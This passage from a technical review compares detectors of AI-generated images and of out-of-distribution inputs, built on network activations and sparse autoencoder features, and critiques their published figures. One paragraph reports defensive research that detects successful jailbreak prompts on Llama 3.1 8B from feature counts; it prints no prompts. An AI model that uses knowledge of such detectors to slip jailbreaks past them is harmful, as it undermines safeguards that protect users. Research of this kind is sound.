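The p-value is one-sided. An image whose activations are lower than those of every real image gets a p-value of 1 at every neuron, so the scan does not flag it as anomalous. This is a serious gap, because in the paired tests on SUN2012, most neurons had lower average activations for Stable Diffusion images than for real ones.

The obvious fix is to use a two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the upper-tail and lower-tail values. This would probably make the reversed result in DCGAN's last layer useful. It helps less after an ordinary ReLU. If a neuron outputs zero for 40% of real images, a zero has a lower-tail p-value of at least 0.4, so it doesn't look unusual on its own. A detector could still count the neurons that output zero and compare that count with the counts for real images.

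Testing only the lower tail is sometimes justified. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) uses an image network whose output vectors should have lengths that follow a known distribution, with unusual images giving shorter vectors. A lower-tail test detected photographs averaged over 8 × 8 blocks of pixels with an AUROC of 99%, and retina images with 95%. These were corrupted or unfamiliar real images, so we can't infer from them whether generated images also give short vectors.

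### The scanned networks had already learned from generated images

Cintas and colleagues present SubsetGAN as a way to detect generated images without labelled examples of them. The scan needs no such examples, but the networks it scanned were trained on them. A discriminator learns by comparing its own generator's output with real images, and the study used PGGAN's discriminator to detect PGGAN faces and StarGAN's to detect StarGAN edits. A difference in those activations is much less surprising than one in a network trained only on photographs.

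They also scanned two general classifiers of fake images, which they had retrained on images from several GANs. The classifiers were already 91–92% accurate on single images. Scanning batches with them gave AUROCs of 94% and 99%, but a much simpler method, counting the images a classifier flags as fake in each batch, might do as well. A classifier that is 91% accurate on both classes will flag about 9 images in a batch of 100 real ones and about 50 in a batch of 100 that is half generated. If its errors are roughly independent, the counts would separate such batches almost perfectly.

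SubsetGAN would be more convincing as an anomaly detector if it worked on a network trained only on real images for another purpose. An earlier method used such a network but needed labelled fakes for its final step.

### Counting active neurons with FakeSpotter

Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019), in *FakeSpotter*, used VGG-Face, a network that recognises people's faces. For each layer, they set a threshold equal to the average activation over all neurons and all training faces, real and fake. They then counted the neurons above the threshold:

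count for layer l = number of neurons in l with an activation above the layer's average.

If a layer's average is 2 and its five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0, its count is 2, because two activations are above the average. The counts from all the convolutional and fully connected layers form a short list, and a small neural network learns to classify the image as real or fake from that list. The network was trained on 5,000 real and 5,000 fake faces for each generator.

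The count doesn't show which neurons are active. But the classifier can learn that fakes have more active neurons in one layer and fewer in another, whereas a one-sided p-value only detects deviations in one direction.

Accuracy was 98.6% on PGGAN faces and about 92% on faces from the newer StyleGAN2. It was only 68% on DFDC, a collection of videos with swapped faces or voices, and AUROC was 67% on Celeb-DF, another face-swap collection. Compression, blur, resizing and noise lowered average AUROC by less than 4%, so the counts probably reflect more than the finest pixel detail.

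Cintas and colleagues compared SubsetGAN with FakeSpotter and with AutoGAN, a classifier that looks for the artefacts GANs leave when they enlarge an image. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | PGGAN precision | PGGAN recall | StarGAN precision | StarGAN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubsetGAN, scanning batches | 94.1 | 90.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| FakeSpotter | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 86.5 |
| AutoGAN | 92.6 | 97.4 | 69.0 | 56.7 |

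The SubsetGAN paper states that SubsetGAN consistently outperformed both rivals, but FakeSpotter did better on fully generated faces. SubsetGAN leads there only by AUROC, with 99.9% against FakeSpotter's 98.5%, and the 99.9% is for telling batches of images apart, while FakeSpotter classifies single images. On single images, SubsetGAN's AUROC was 95.0%.

SubsetGAN's lead on edited faces is large, even on single images (99.9% against 88.1%). An edit may affect only a few neurons, and a search for small groups of neurons should detect that more easily than a count over a whole layer. However, SubsetGAN also had the advantage of using StarGAN's own discriminator. The figures for the other two methods are the same as in the original FakeSpotter study, so the test images probably differed too.

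### Scanning inside a generator

Subset scanning can also work on the network that makes the images. In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) used it to look for a generator's novel outputs. Their reference set was the generator's activations while it produced ordinary samples. To get novel samples, they used a "creative" version of the generator that switches on usually inactive neurons. Nine people then labelled samples as creative or not.

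When 10% of a batch was creative, scanning the generator's activations gave AUROCs of 95–97% on three collections of simple images, compared with 71–79% for scanning the pixels. This is good evidence that scanning activations can detect differences that scanning pixels misses, but the test favoured the method because the creative samples were made by switching on unusual neurons, and the scan looks for unusually active neurons. On single images, AUROC was only 53–63%, so the method could detect that a batch contained creative images but could barely identify which ones.

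In another test, with a generator of paintings, ten people judged images the scan had selected and found 78% of them creative on average. The method needs access to the running generator, so it can't check a picture found online.

### Distance from real images in a frozen network

Recent work has moved from GANs to diffusion models, and from discriminators to large general-purpose image networks. Researchers keep these networks frozen, reading their activations without further training. The simplest such detector measures how far an image's activations are from those of real images.

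Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, scored each test image by the average distance from its final DINOv2 activations to those of its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 real images. AUROC was 57% over images from seven generators. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with all files compressed in the same way, it was 49%. Both results are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the generated images were hard to distinguish from real ones by this measure.

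*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports more promising results for CLIP, with real images forming a compact cluster and most generated ones lying outside it. But it concludes that relying on this gap alone limits accuracy unless the network is trained further. General anomaly detectors don't do well either. *CLIP-Flow* (2025) compares three of them on 19 sets of generated images, and their average scores out of 100 were 64, 51 and 43. The best detector's scores ranged from 41 to 98 across the sets.

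### Disturbing the image and watching the activations

Another approach is to change an image slightly and measure how far its activations move. RIGID does this by adding random noise, and assumes that the activations move less for real images than for generated ones. Zhou and Wang found that whether this assumption holds depends on the generator and the amount of noise. The table gives AUROC in percent for DINOv2's final layer.

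| Noise level | BigGAN | GLIDE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 53.4 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 82.3 | 40.5 |
| 0.30 | 44.6 | 39.4 | 14.9 |

At the highest noise level, Stable Diffusion images moved much less than real ones. SubsetGAN's one-sided p-value also assumes a direction, and a detector that assumes the wrong one does worse than guessing. Using labelled images to choose the direction solves this for known generators, but a new generator may behave differently.

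Middle layers often work better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, blurred each image and measured how much the activations changed in each layer of CLIP. They picked the best layer, the thirteenth, using labelled images from GenImage. Their method's average AUROC on GenImage was 93%, compared with 81% for RIGID and 90% for AIDE, the best of the trained detectors they compared.

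Using the same layer, the method reached 89% on Forensics Small, a benchmark with images from 4,803 generators. RIGID reached 64%, and the best of the trained competing methods reached 85%. This is the better test because the layer was already fixed. The method doesn't train on generated images in the usual sense, but it needs some of them to choose a layer.

Pandey compared several detectors with thresholds set on real images alone, which is closer to how an anomaly detector would work. His own untrained score reuses his autoencoder test, with one decoder for every generator. AEROBLADE, an older method, directly compares the image with its autoencoder copy using a measure of visual similarity. SimLBR is a small classifier on DINOv3's final layer, trained on real and generated images. The table gives the percentage of generated images detected when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5%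 of real ones.

| Detector | Generated images in training | GenImage | Chameleon | Synthbuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID, with DINOv3 | 0 | 36.6 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| AEROBLADE | 0 | 56.8 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| Pandey's untrained score | 0 | 43.6 | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Pandey's classifier, trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies | 0 | 87.5 | 33.9 | 84.5 |
| SimLBR | 162,000 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 80.3 |

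The three untrained scores miss most generated images in almost every test. AEROBLADE does best of the three on GenImage, but it flags 48% of slightly blurred real photographs there. Detectors trained on autoencoder copies match SimLBR on two benchmarks but not on Chameleon's web images. A single resize with JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowers the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19–27 percentage points, and web images have often been through both.

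Which layers work better also depends on the dataset. Pandey's classifier uses activations from middle layers. A version that used only the final layer detected fewer images on GenImage (79.5%) but far more on Chameleon (61.2%). This is probably because the middle layers keep more of the trace left by the decoder, which web processing destroys.

### Picking out individual neurons

Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DNA*, share SubsetGAN's idea that a small group of neurons carries most of the signal, but they find the group with labelled images. They first compare real and generated images layer by layer to locate the most useful layers, which in a 24-layer version of CLIP were 12 to 18. They then train a linear classifier on each layer and score every neuron:

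score = |average gradient × average activation × classifier weight|.

The gradient measures how much the classifier's error changes when the neuron's activation changes. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active, the classifier gives it weight, and its activation affects the answer. A final classifier uses only the neurons that score above a cut-off, set at the bend in the ranked scores.

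Accuracy on GenImage was 96.5%. On images from five newer generators that weren't in the training data, it ranged from 91.6% to 96.2%, with 95.0% for FLUX. The published average for these five is 96.4%, but the individual figures average 94.1%, which is still 3 percentage points above the best competing method.

The classifier relies on the selected neurons. When Dou and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 65.1%, compared with 92.0% when they zeroed other neurons with similarly large activations. On Midjourney images, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 59.3%.

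Dou and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the knowledge needed for detection is confined to these neurons. A detector built from random neurons, excluding all the selected ones, was still 89% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 98% for the selected group. In the zeroing test, average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, fell only from 97.9% to 90.6%. The remaining neurons still ranked most images correctly, so much of the lost accuracy probably came from a threshold that no longer fitted.

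These comparisons leave out SubsetGAN, and its own tests used only GANs, so we can't rank it against the newer detectors. The obvious next experiment is to run subset scanning, with two-sided p-values, on the middle layers of a frozen network such as DINOv3. If the signal is as widely spread as the results with random neurons suggest, searching for a small group of neurons may have little advantage over using the whole layer.

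### Does the network need to have seen generated images?

A frozen network may still have been trained on generated images originally, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this of recent networks trained on web data. They tested the idea with two versions of DINOv3 that have the same architecture, one trained on web images and the other on satellite photographs. With a linear classifier on top, the web version recognised 90% of the generated images in Chameleon, while the satellite version recognised 12%. On GenImage, overall accuracy was 96% for the web version and 71% for the satellite version.

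They conclude that the ability depends entirely on having generated images in the training data. But the satellite version had also never processed ordinary photographs of people, animals or rooms, so its features may suit such pictures badly. Using their selected neurons, Dou and colleagues reached an average precision of 95.4% with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which predates modern generators and so contains none of their images. The two studies used different tests and measures, but together they suggest that training on generated images helps, especially with web images, but isn't strictly necessary.

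A classifier can fail to use the difference between real and generated images even when their features differ clearly. Perception Encoder is a network trained on images with captions, some of which may identify a picture as AI-generated. According to *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), its features separate real and generated images more clearly than DINOv3's do. But when a linear classifier was trained on each network's features using Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the one for Perception Encoder averaged 84.8% accuracy on nine sets of web images, compared with 94.3% for DINOv3. Perception Encoder's classifier had probably learned traits specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of the more general difference between real and generated images.

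## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the features they activate

A detector can also compare an input's sparse features with those of normal inputs, which requires no examples of anomalies. Three detectors from 2026 do this, two for photographs and one for text. The photograph detectors perform about as well as the best methods that use no SAE, but they miss most unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones.

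Nearly all the evidence concerns unfamiliar real inputs. The image tests use photographs, digitally corrupted photographs, X-rays, handwritten digits and artworks, but no generated images. Generated text appears in one study, where it is the normal class.

### Similarity to the predicted class

Karmacharya and colleagues' detector, SAID, takes a trained image classifier and adds a Top-k SAE at each of several layers, trained on the classifier's own training images. For each class and layer, it stores the average of the sparse features over that class's training images, which gives 4,000 averages for 1,000 classes and four layers.

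For a new image, the classifier predicts a class c. At each layer l, SAID takes the cosine similarity between the image's sparse features z and the stored average μ for that class:

s = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖).

The final score is the mean of s over the layers, and a low score marks the image as OOD. For example, if the four layers give 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

### Shares of activation among core features

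Oh and colleagues use a single Top-k SAE on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that splits each image into a grid of small patches. The SAE represents the network's final summary of the whole image with 128 active features out of 7,680. They average the feature activations over each class's training images and call the result a class activation profile. The 15% of features with the highest averages are the class's core features, which gives 1,152 per class.

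The score compares how an image and its predicted class divide their activation among those core features. If Sᵢ is the image's activation of core feature i and Cᵢ is the class average, the shares are

Pᵢ = Sᵢ / (S₁ + S₂ + …) and Qᵢ = Cᵢ / (C₁ + C₂ + …).

The Energy Profile Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), where Pᵢ is core feature i's share of the image's total core-feature activation and Qᵢ is its share in the class average. A high value marks the image as out-of-distribution. For example, if a class's three core features have average activations of 4, 2 and 1, their shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. An image that activates all three at 2 has equal shares and a divergence of 0.15.

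Both detectors compare an image with its predicted class, but ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 19% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs must therefore accept at least 14 of every 19 misclassified ones, even though the detector compares them with the wrong class. This probably harms detection less than the numbers suggest, because many mistakes involve similar classes. Oh and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies, compared with 0.03 for Shih-Tzus and passenger cars.

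### Rare features and reconstruction error

The energy score of Suresh and colleagues needs no classes, so it suits language models. It adds two quantities:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

In the first, s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data. In the second, zᵢ is the activation of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training inputs on which that feature is active. A feature with activation 2 adds 2 × ln 999, or 13.8, if it is active on 0.1% of training inputs. It adds nothing if it is active on half of them and subtracts 4.4 if it is active on 90%.

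If a feature is active with probability p, recording that it is active takes −ln p nats of information, and recording that it is inactive takes −ln(1 − p). The weight can be interpreted as the first amount minus the second. This interpretation doesn't explain why the weight is multiplied by the feature's strength, which lets one strong feature count as much as several weak ones. The weight is also infinite for a feature that was never active in training, so a working detector needs a minimum value of p.

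It's unclear how much the reconstruction error contributes to the score. In the formula as written, the error adds about 1 to a typical input's score, but the mean score on clean stories is 527.9. Either the active features account for nearly all of the score, or the researchers scaled the error differently in practice.

Neuron activation coverage, a method from 2024, applied a similar idea to ordinary neurons. It estimates which activation values are common for each neuron on training data, accounting for the neuron's influence on the output, and flags inputs that produce uncommon values. An unusually low value can therefore count as evidence of an anomaly, whereas in the energy score a rare feature can raise the total only by being active.

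### The same inputs under all three scores

The table extends the earlier example of five features. Here the class average matches the familiar input, the core features are F1 to F3, and the detector uses one layer. F1 to F3 are each active on 10% of training inputs, and F4 and F5 on 1%. The last column leaves out reconstruction error. A lower cosine indicates a more anomalous input, as does a higher value in either of the other two columns.

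| Input | F1 to F5 | Cosine | Divergence | Energy from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Other features active | 4, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22.6 |
| Same features, half as strong | 2, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 7.7 |
| More features active | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Same features, flatter profile | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 13.2 |

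All three scores flag the input that activates other features. Extra features hardly affect the cosine and don't affect the divergence, which is computed only over the core. The cosine and the divergence rate the flatter profile as unusual, but the energy score rates it as slightly more normal than the familiar input.

None of the scores flags the weakened input. The cosine and the divergence ignore overall strength, and the energy score falls by half. On SUN2012, generated images tended to activate the relevant neurons less strongly than photographs did. If a generator weakened all features evenly, these detectors would miss the difference.

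### Results on unfamiliar photographs

On ViT-B/16, SAID's published averages are 92.4% AUROC and 26.4% FPR95, against 87.3% and 41.0% for the divergence. But SAID's average covers eight test sets, and three of them (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays) are easy to tell from ImageNet photographs. SAID's AUROC is at least 98% on each of those three, which raises its average AUROC.

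The two studies share five test sets. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD, meaning they contain objects similar to ImageNet's classes. iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD because their content is less similar.

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 other detectors on the same five sets. Methods that appear in more than one of the studies get nearly the same results in each, so comparing results across studies is reasonable. The table gives average AUROC and FPR95 over the five sets, in percent. A dash marks a combination with no published result.

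| Detector | Uses an SAE | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | Yes | 88.9 / 38.8 | 84.0 / 46.7 | – |
| Energy Profile Divergence | Yes | 87.3 / 41.0 | – | 86.0 / 43.6 |
| RMDS | No | 87.6 / 43.6 | 82.4 / 51.2 | 86.7 / 44.0 |
| MDS++ | No | 87.9 / 41.2 | 87.0 / 39.9 | 87.8 / 42.2 |
| ASH | No | 52.2 / 95.8 | 88.7 / 37.1 | 45.4 / 94.8 |

MDS++ and RMDS both use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from a class average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. MDS++ first scales all activation vectors to the same length, and RMDS subtracts the image's distance to the average of all training images. ASH removes most of a late layer's activations before the network computes its output.

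On the shared sets, SAID's lead over the divergence shrinks to 1.6 points of AUROC and 2.2 points of FPR95. Nearly all of the FPR95 lead comes from Textures, a collection of close-up patterns, where SAID accepts 20% of OOD images and the divergence accepts 30%. Over the other four sets, FPR95 averages 43.4% for SAID and 43.6% for the divergence.

The divergence has the lowest FPR95 in Oh and colleagues' main comparison on ViT-B/16. However, their supplementary results include a run of MDS++ that averages 88.7% AUROC and 39.5% FPR95, better than the divergence on both measures. Shin and Kim's run of MDS++ gave 87.9% AUROC and 41.2% FPR95. The difference between these two runs is almost as large as SAID's lead, and it isn't clear that either SAE detector beats this simpler method.

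SAID does worse on ResNet-50. Karmacharya and colleagues report that it has the highest average AUROC over eight sets, but only by 0.3 points, and an older method, ViM, has a lower FPR95 (29.3% against 30.5%). On the five shared sets, a detector that uses only the classifier's largest raw output matches SAID's AUROC of 84.3%. ASH, which they didn't include, does much better, although it is close to guessing or worse on the other two networks. Someone choosing a detector should test the candidates on the network they will use.

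For Swin, another transformer, the divergence study reports conflicting averages. The divergence does worse than RMDS on FPR95 in the main table (44.0% against 41.4%) but slightly better in the supplement (43.6% against 43.9%). The results for individual test sets average to the supplement's figures, and Shin and Kim's 44.0% for RMDS also supports them. The divergence still does worse than RMDS on AUROC. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, as the normal data, the divergence had an FPR95 of 45.4%, compared with 40.2% for ViM.

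Results also differ between the studies for cosine similarity. It worked best of the measures Karmacharya and colleagues tried for SAID, but when Oh and colleagues used it in place of their divergence, AUROC fell from 87.3% to 81.4% and FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 57.5%. SAID averages several layers and keeps a larger share of its features active, so the best measure may depend on the SAE setup.

### Why earlier layers help

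SAID's advantage on Textures probably comes from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that Textures and ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with computer-generated blur, noise and other corruption, were easiest to detect in earlier layers. NINCO and ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, were easiest to detect in the final layer. In their plots of sparse features, the types of corruption formed separate clusters in layers 4 and 7, but corrupted and clean images largely overlapped in the final layer.

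This makes sense for a classifier, which should give a blurred dog the same label as a sharp one. By the last layer, it has discarded much of the information about blur. The same may apply to the traces that an image generator's decoder leaves, which Pandey detected much better in intermediate layers than in the final one. Nobody has published a test of SAID on generated images, but it would be worth doing.

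Adding earlier layers improved SAID's AUROC on every test set. It improved a nearest-neighbour detector even more, including when that detector used the original activations, so the benefit doesn't depend on SAEs. SAID still had the higher AUROC, and it stores one average per class and layer, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector must store and search a large reference set. Adding layers sometimes made RMDS worse.

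Picking the best layer in advance would require examples of the anomalies. SAID instead weights all its layers equally, which worked about as well as the alternatives.

Karmacharya and colleagues also checked whether SAID's features made sense for the images that activated them. GPT-5.5 described each feature from the training images that activated it most, then judged whether the leading features' descriptions fitted 200 normal and 400 OOD images. The descriptions fitted the normal images more often, especially in later layers. They can help a person understand an alarm, but the difference in fit is partly a consequence of the method, because descriptions based only on ImageNet photographs may not fit a new kind of object.

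### Typos, Shakespeare and modern poems

Suresh and colleagues tested the energy score on their small TinyStories model. They used a program to add typos to a chosen share of words, one per word, without changing word length. With typos in 80% of words, the energy score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 98.2%, and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 78.4%.

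With typos in 20% of words, the figures were 81.5%, 76.2% and 57.3%. The advantage over the Mahalanobis distance was larger on this harder task, but both detectors made many more mistakes.

The researchers also show how to set a threshold from clean text alone. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores and flag any input that scores more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. At two standard deviations, the detector accepts 97.7% of clean stories and flags 99.8% of stories with typos in 80% of words. At three, it accepts 99.8% of clean stories and flags 88.6% of the corrupted ones. This corruption is very heavy, so the same thresholds may miss subtler changes.

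The score gave similar results at every layer when the texts had 80% typos. This doesn't conflict with SAID's results, because two layers that each classify nearly every text correctly must also agree on nearly every text. A subtler change would better test whether the choice of layer matters.

Human writing scored as more anomalous than machine writing. The mean energy was 527.9 for the GPT-4 stories, 558.0 for modern poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare. Stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7. The poems and plays differ from children's stories in much more than authorship, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. But the result fits the earlier concern that human writing can look unusual when the reference data is machine-written.

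A harder test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 of them on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the 4,571 successful ones tended to activate more features at the last token. Of the 100 features that correlated most with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Choosing features by that correlation makes a gap likely, so a detector's accuracy is more informative. A one-class classifier that used the number of additional features was right 67.8% of the time, which suggests a real signal that is too weak to rely on alone.

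### Different features, weaker features or more features

The three studies seem to disagree about which features unfamiliar inputs activate. Karmacharya and colleagues found that these inputs activated distinct sets of features. Oh and colleagues found that they activated the predicted class's features, but more weakly. Suresh and colleagues found that they activated up to nearly 30% more features.

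All three descriptions can fit one input. Suppose a familiar image gives features F1 to F5 the values 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and an unfamiliar one gives them 2, 0.7, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9. An SAE with no limit on active features would have three active for the familiar image and five for the unfamiliar one. A Top-k SAE with k = 3 would keep F1, F2 and F3 for the familiar image but F1, F4 and F5 for the unfamiliar one. F1, the strongest feature of the class, is still active for the unfamiliar image, but at half its usual strength.

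The type of SAE therefore limits what each study could find. SAID and the divergence use Top-k SAEs, so an unusual image can't produce the increase that Suresh and colleagues saw. If a class's usual features weaken enough to fall out of the top k, other features normally replace them, so weakening looks like a change of features.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. The increase was found in a language model, while the other two findings come from image classifiers, and their inputs are just as different. Running an SAE with an L1 penalty on the five image sets would show whether unfamiliar photographs also activate more features.

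The phrase "distinct sets" is also a problem, because even two normal images of the same class can activate mostly different features. Shin and Kim measured the overlap between such images with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that either image activates. The average was only about 0.09 on ViT-B/16. Each image had 32 active features, so two images shared only about five.

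It would therefore mean little if an OOD image activated mostly different features from one normal image, because a second normal image would do the same. SAID and the divergence avoid this by comparing each image with an average over many images. The overlap would probably be higher with the larger values of k that those two detectors use, but any claim that OOD images activate distinct features still requires comparing normal images with each other. The SUN2012 study also lacks this comparison.

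Comparing the number of active features also requires controlling for the number of tokens. In the small model, each character is one token and the typos don't change a word's length, so clean and altered stories have the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller increase in active features, of up to 10.2% on one set of exam questions with typos in 75% of words. Its tokens are whole words or pieces of words, and a typo can split one token into several, so some of the additional features may come from the extra tokens.

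### When only familiar features count

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors built on image classifiers succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. One piece of evidence is that images of new kinds of object produce fewer strong activations.

A detector that checks only whether familiar features are present can miss an unfamiliar object when the image also contains a familiar one. For example, a photograph of a dog beside an unknown machine still activates the features for dogs, so the detector will accept it as in-distribution.

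SAID and the divergence both have this weakness to some degree. In the table of five features, adding two new features left the divergence at zero and lowered the cosine only to 0.99. The energy score is different because it counts both rare features and reconstruction error as evidence of something new. But like any score computed from the network's activations, it can respond to an unfamiliar object only if the object changes those activations.

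*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that this causes consistent misses when an anomaly consists of truly new features that the trained network represents badly. The paper's method looks for parts of the input that the known features don't explain and counts them towards the anomaly score, which reduced misses. Reconstruction error in an SAE follows the same principle, but it measures what the SAE fails to explain about the activations, not what the network fails to represent about the image.

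Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *COSTARR* that the last step of classification loses some evidence of novelty. A classifier computes each class's score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. A feature with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.01 for the predicted class adds only 0.05 to the score, even if its presence is very unusual for that class. Their detector uses the features both before and after the multiplication, and their tests show that it needs both. This is a good reason to examine activations directly instead of relying on the network's output, with or without an SAE.

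### Objects that resemble a known class

Familiarity also helps explain why near-OOD images are hard to detect. Shin and Kim report that far-OOD images largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them much as normal images do. However, Oh and colleagues found weaker activations on NINCO, a near-OOD set, so near-OOD and far-OOD images differ in degree.

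On ViT-B/16, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal photographs, SAID wrongly accepts 21% of far-OOD images and 66% of near-OOD ones. On SSB-Hard alone, it accepts 84%.

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, uses an SAE to pick the 16 sparse features with the highest average activation for each class. It then ignores the sparse activations and uses only the features' directions, which define a 16-dimensional space for that class. An image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average within that space.

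Suppose a class normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another. An image that is 1 unit from the average along the first direction contributes (1/2)², or 0.25, to the squared distance. The same deviation along the second contributes (1/0.5)², or 4. A slightly wrong version of a familiar object can therefore get a high score if it deviates along a direction in which the class hardly varies.

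PLUS adds this score to an existing detector's score, after putting both on the same scale and giving PLUS half the weight. Shin and Kim tried 18 detectors on seven networks, and AUROC on the near-OOD sets rose in all 126 combinations. Detectors that did poorly on their own improved the most, such as one on ViT-B/16 that rose from 39% to 59%. Adding PLUS to MDS++ raised near-OOD AUROC from 79.9% to 81.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 74.7% to 78.2% on ResNet-50.

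These gains are consistent, but MDS++ with PLUS still accepts 64% of near-OOD images on ViT-B/16, compared with 66% for MDS++ alone. AUROC fell by about one point on the far-OOD sets, so overall AUROC barely changed.

The choice of directions matters. PLUS gave essentially no improvement over MDS++ when it used 16 random directions or 16 randomly chosen sparse features. It's less clear that the directions have to come from an SAE. Shin and Kim also tried directions from principal component analysis on each class's training images, which did slightly better than the SAE on ViT-B/16 (81.6% against 81.2%) and Swin (81.4% against 80.9%). The SAE did better on ResNet-50 (78.2% against 76.7%) and was more consistent across all seven networks.

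PLUS may be the most relevant of these methods to realistic generated images. A generated dog with slightly wrong fur should activate most of the features for dogs, so it would resemble near-OOD images more than far-OOD ones. It is unknown whether the errors of image generators fall along the directions that PLUS measures.

### Requests outside a system's scope

A language model for customer service may need to reject questions about medicine, even though its training data included plenty of medical text. "Normal" here means the kind of request the operator chose to support. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for this task that follows sparse features from one layer to the next.

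At each layer of a Gemma 2 model, the method averages the sparse features over the text, discards features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. It records only which features are active, not their strengths. From normal texts, it then counts how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next. The estimated probability of that transition is

p(j | i) = (Cᵢⱼ + α) / (Nᵢ + αD),

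where Cᵢⱼ is the count for the pair, Nᵢ is the total count for all pairs that start with i, D is the number of features in a layer, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs above zero. The anomaly score is the average of −ln p over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose D is 5, α is 1 and feature i has a total count of 10. A pair that occurred 8 times has a probability of 9/15 and contributes 0.51. A pair that never occurred has a probability of 1/15 and contributes 2.71.

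The table compares this method with a likelihood ratio, which requires a second copy of the language model trained further on normal text. A text counts as normal if the second copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Both methods use Gemma-2-2B, and the figures are AUROC and FPR95 in percent.

| Normal text | OOD text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
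| 20 Newsgroups posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 97.8 / 11.0 | 99.9 / 0.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 91.7 / 62.4 | 99.8 / 0.7 |
| One AGNews topic | The other three topics | 92.0 / 36.3 | 76.5 / 72.8 |
| Five kinds of SNIPS request | Two other kinds | 97.0 / 15.3 | 97.5 / 15.3 |
| 150 kinds of CLINC150 request | Requests outside those 150 | 73.9 / 83.3 | 86.6 / 56.1 |

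The likelihood ratio is nearly perfect when the two sources are very different. Feature transitions do much better on AGNews, where the texts are all news items and differ only in topic. This is good evidence that sparse features capture topic well. The result on SST-2 is harder to interpret, because its single sentences also differ from newsgroup posts in length and format. IMDB reviews are closer in length to the posts, and the method has much more trouble detecting them.

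Following features between layers seems to improve detection. In a simpler version of the method, checking features one layer at a time gave an AUROC of 84.5%, and checking pairs from neighbouring layers raised it to 91.6%. Sequences of three layers did no better. The pairs also contain more information about which features occur together, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from the order of the layers.

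Shaheen and Mendelson also replaced the sparse features with the original activations, which lowered AUROC on AGNews from 91.2% to 75.3%. They take this as support for using an SAE. But their test kept only the identities of the 32 strongest activations, which discards most of the information in a layer where nearly every neuron is active. A detector that used the full activations might do much better.

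They attribute the bad result on CLINC150 to sparse features that are too coarse to distinguish 150 specific kinds of request. AUROC rose to 83.6% with the larger Gemma-2-9B, which fits this explanation, although the larger model did worse on AGNews and SNIPS. Another cause may be that the method pools the transitions from all 150 kinds of request into one table, so an unfamiliar request can mix transitions from banking and car repair and still look normal. SAID and the divergence reduce this risk by comparing each input with a single class.

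Many of the errors on AGNews are reasonable. With business news as the normal class, the OOD texts that the detector scored as most normal included technology articles about Intel's profits and Gateway's quarterly loss. Shaheen and Mendelson list the feature transitions behind such decisions, with a short description of each feature. However, they select the transitions with the highest −ln p, which made the article look most unusual. To explain why the detector accepted an article, they should list the transitions with the lowest values.

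## Training a detector on synthetic anomalies

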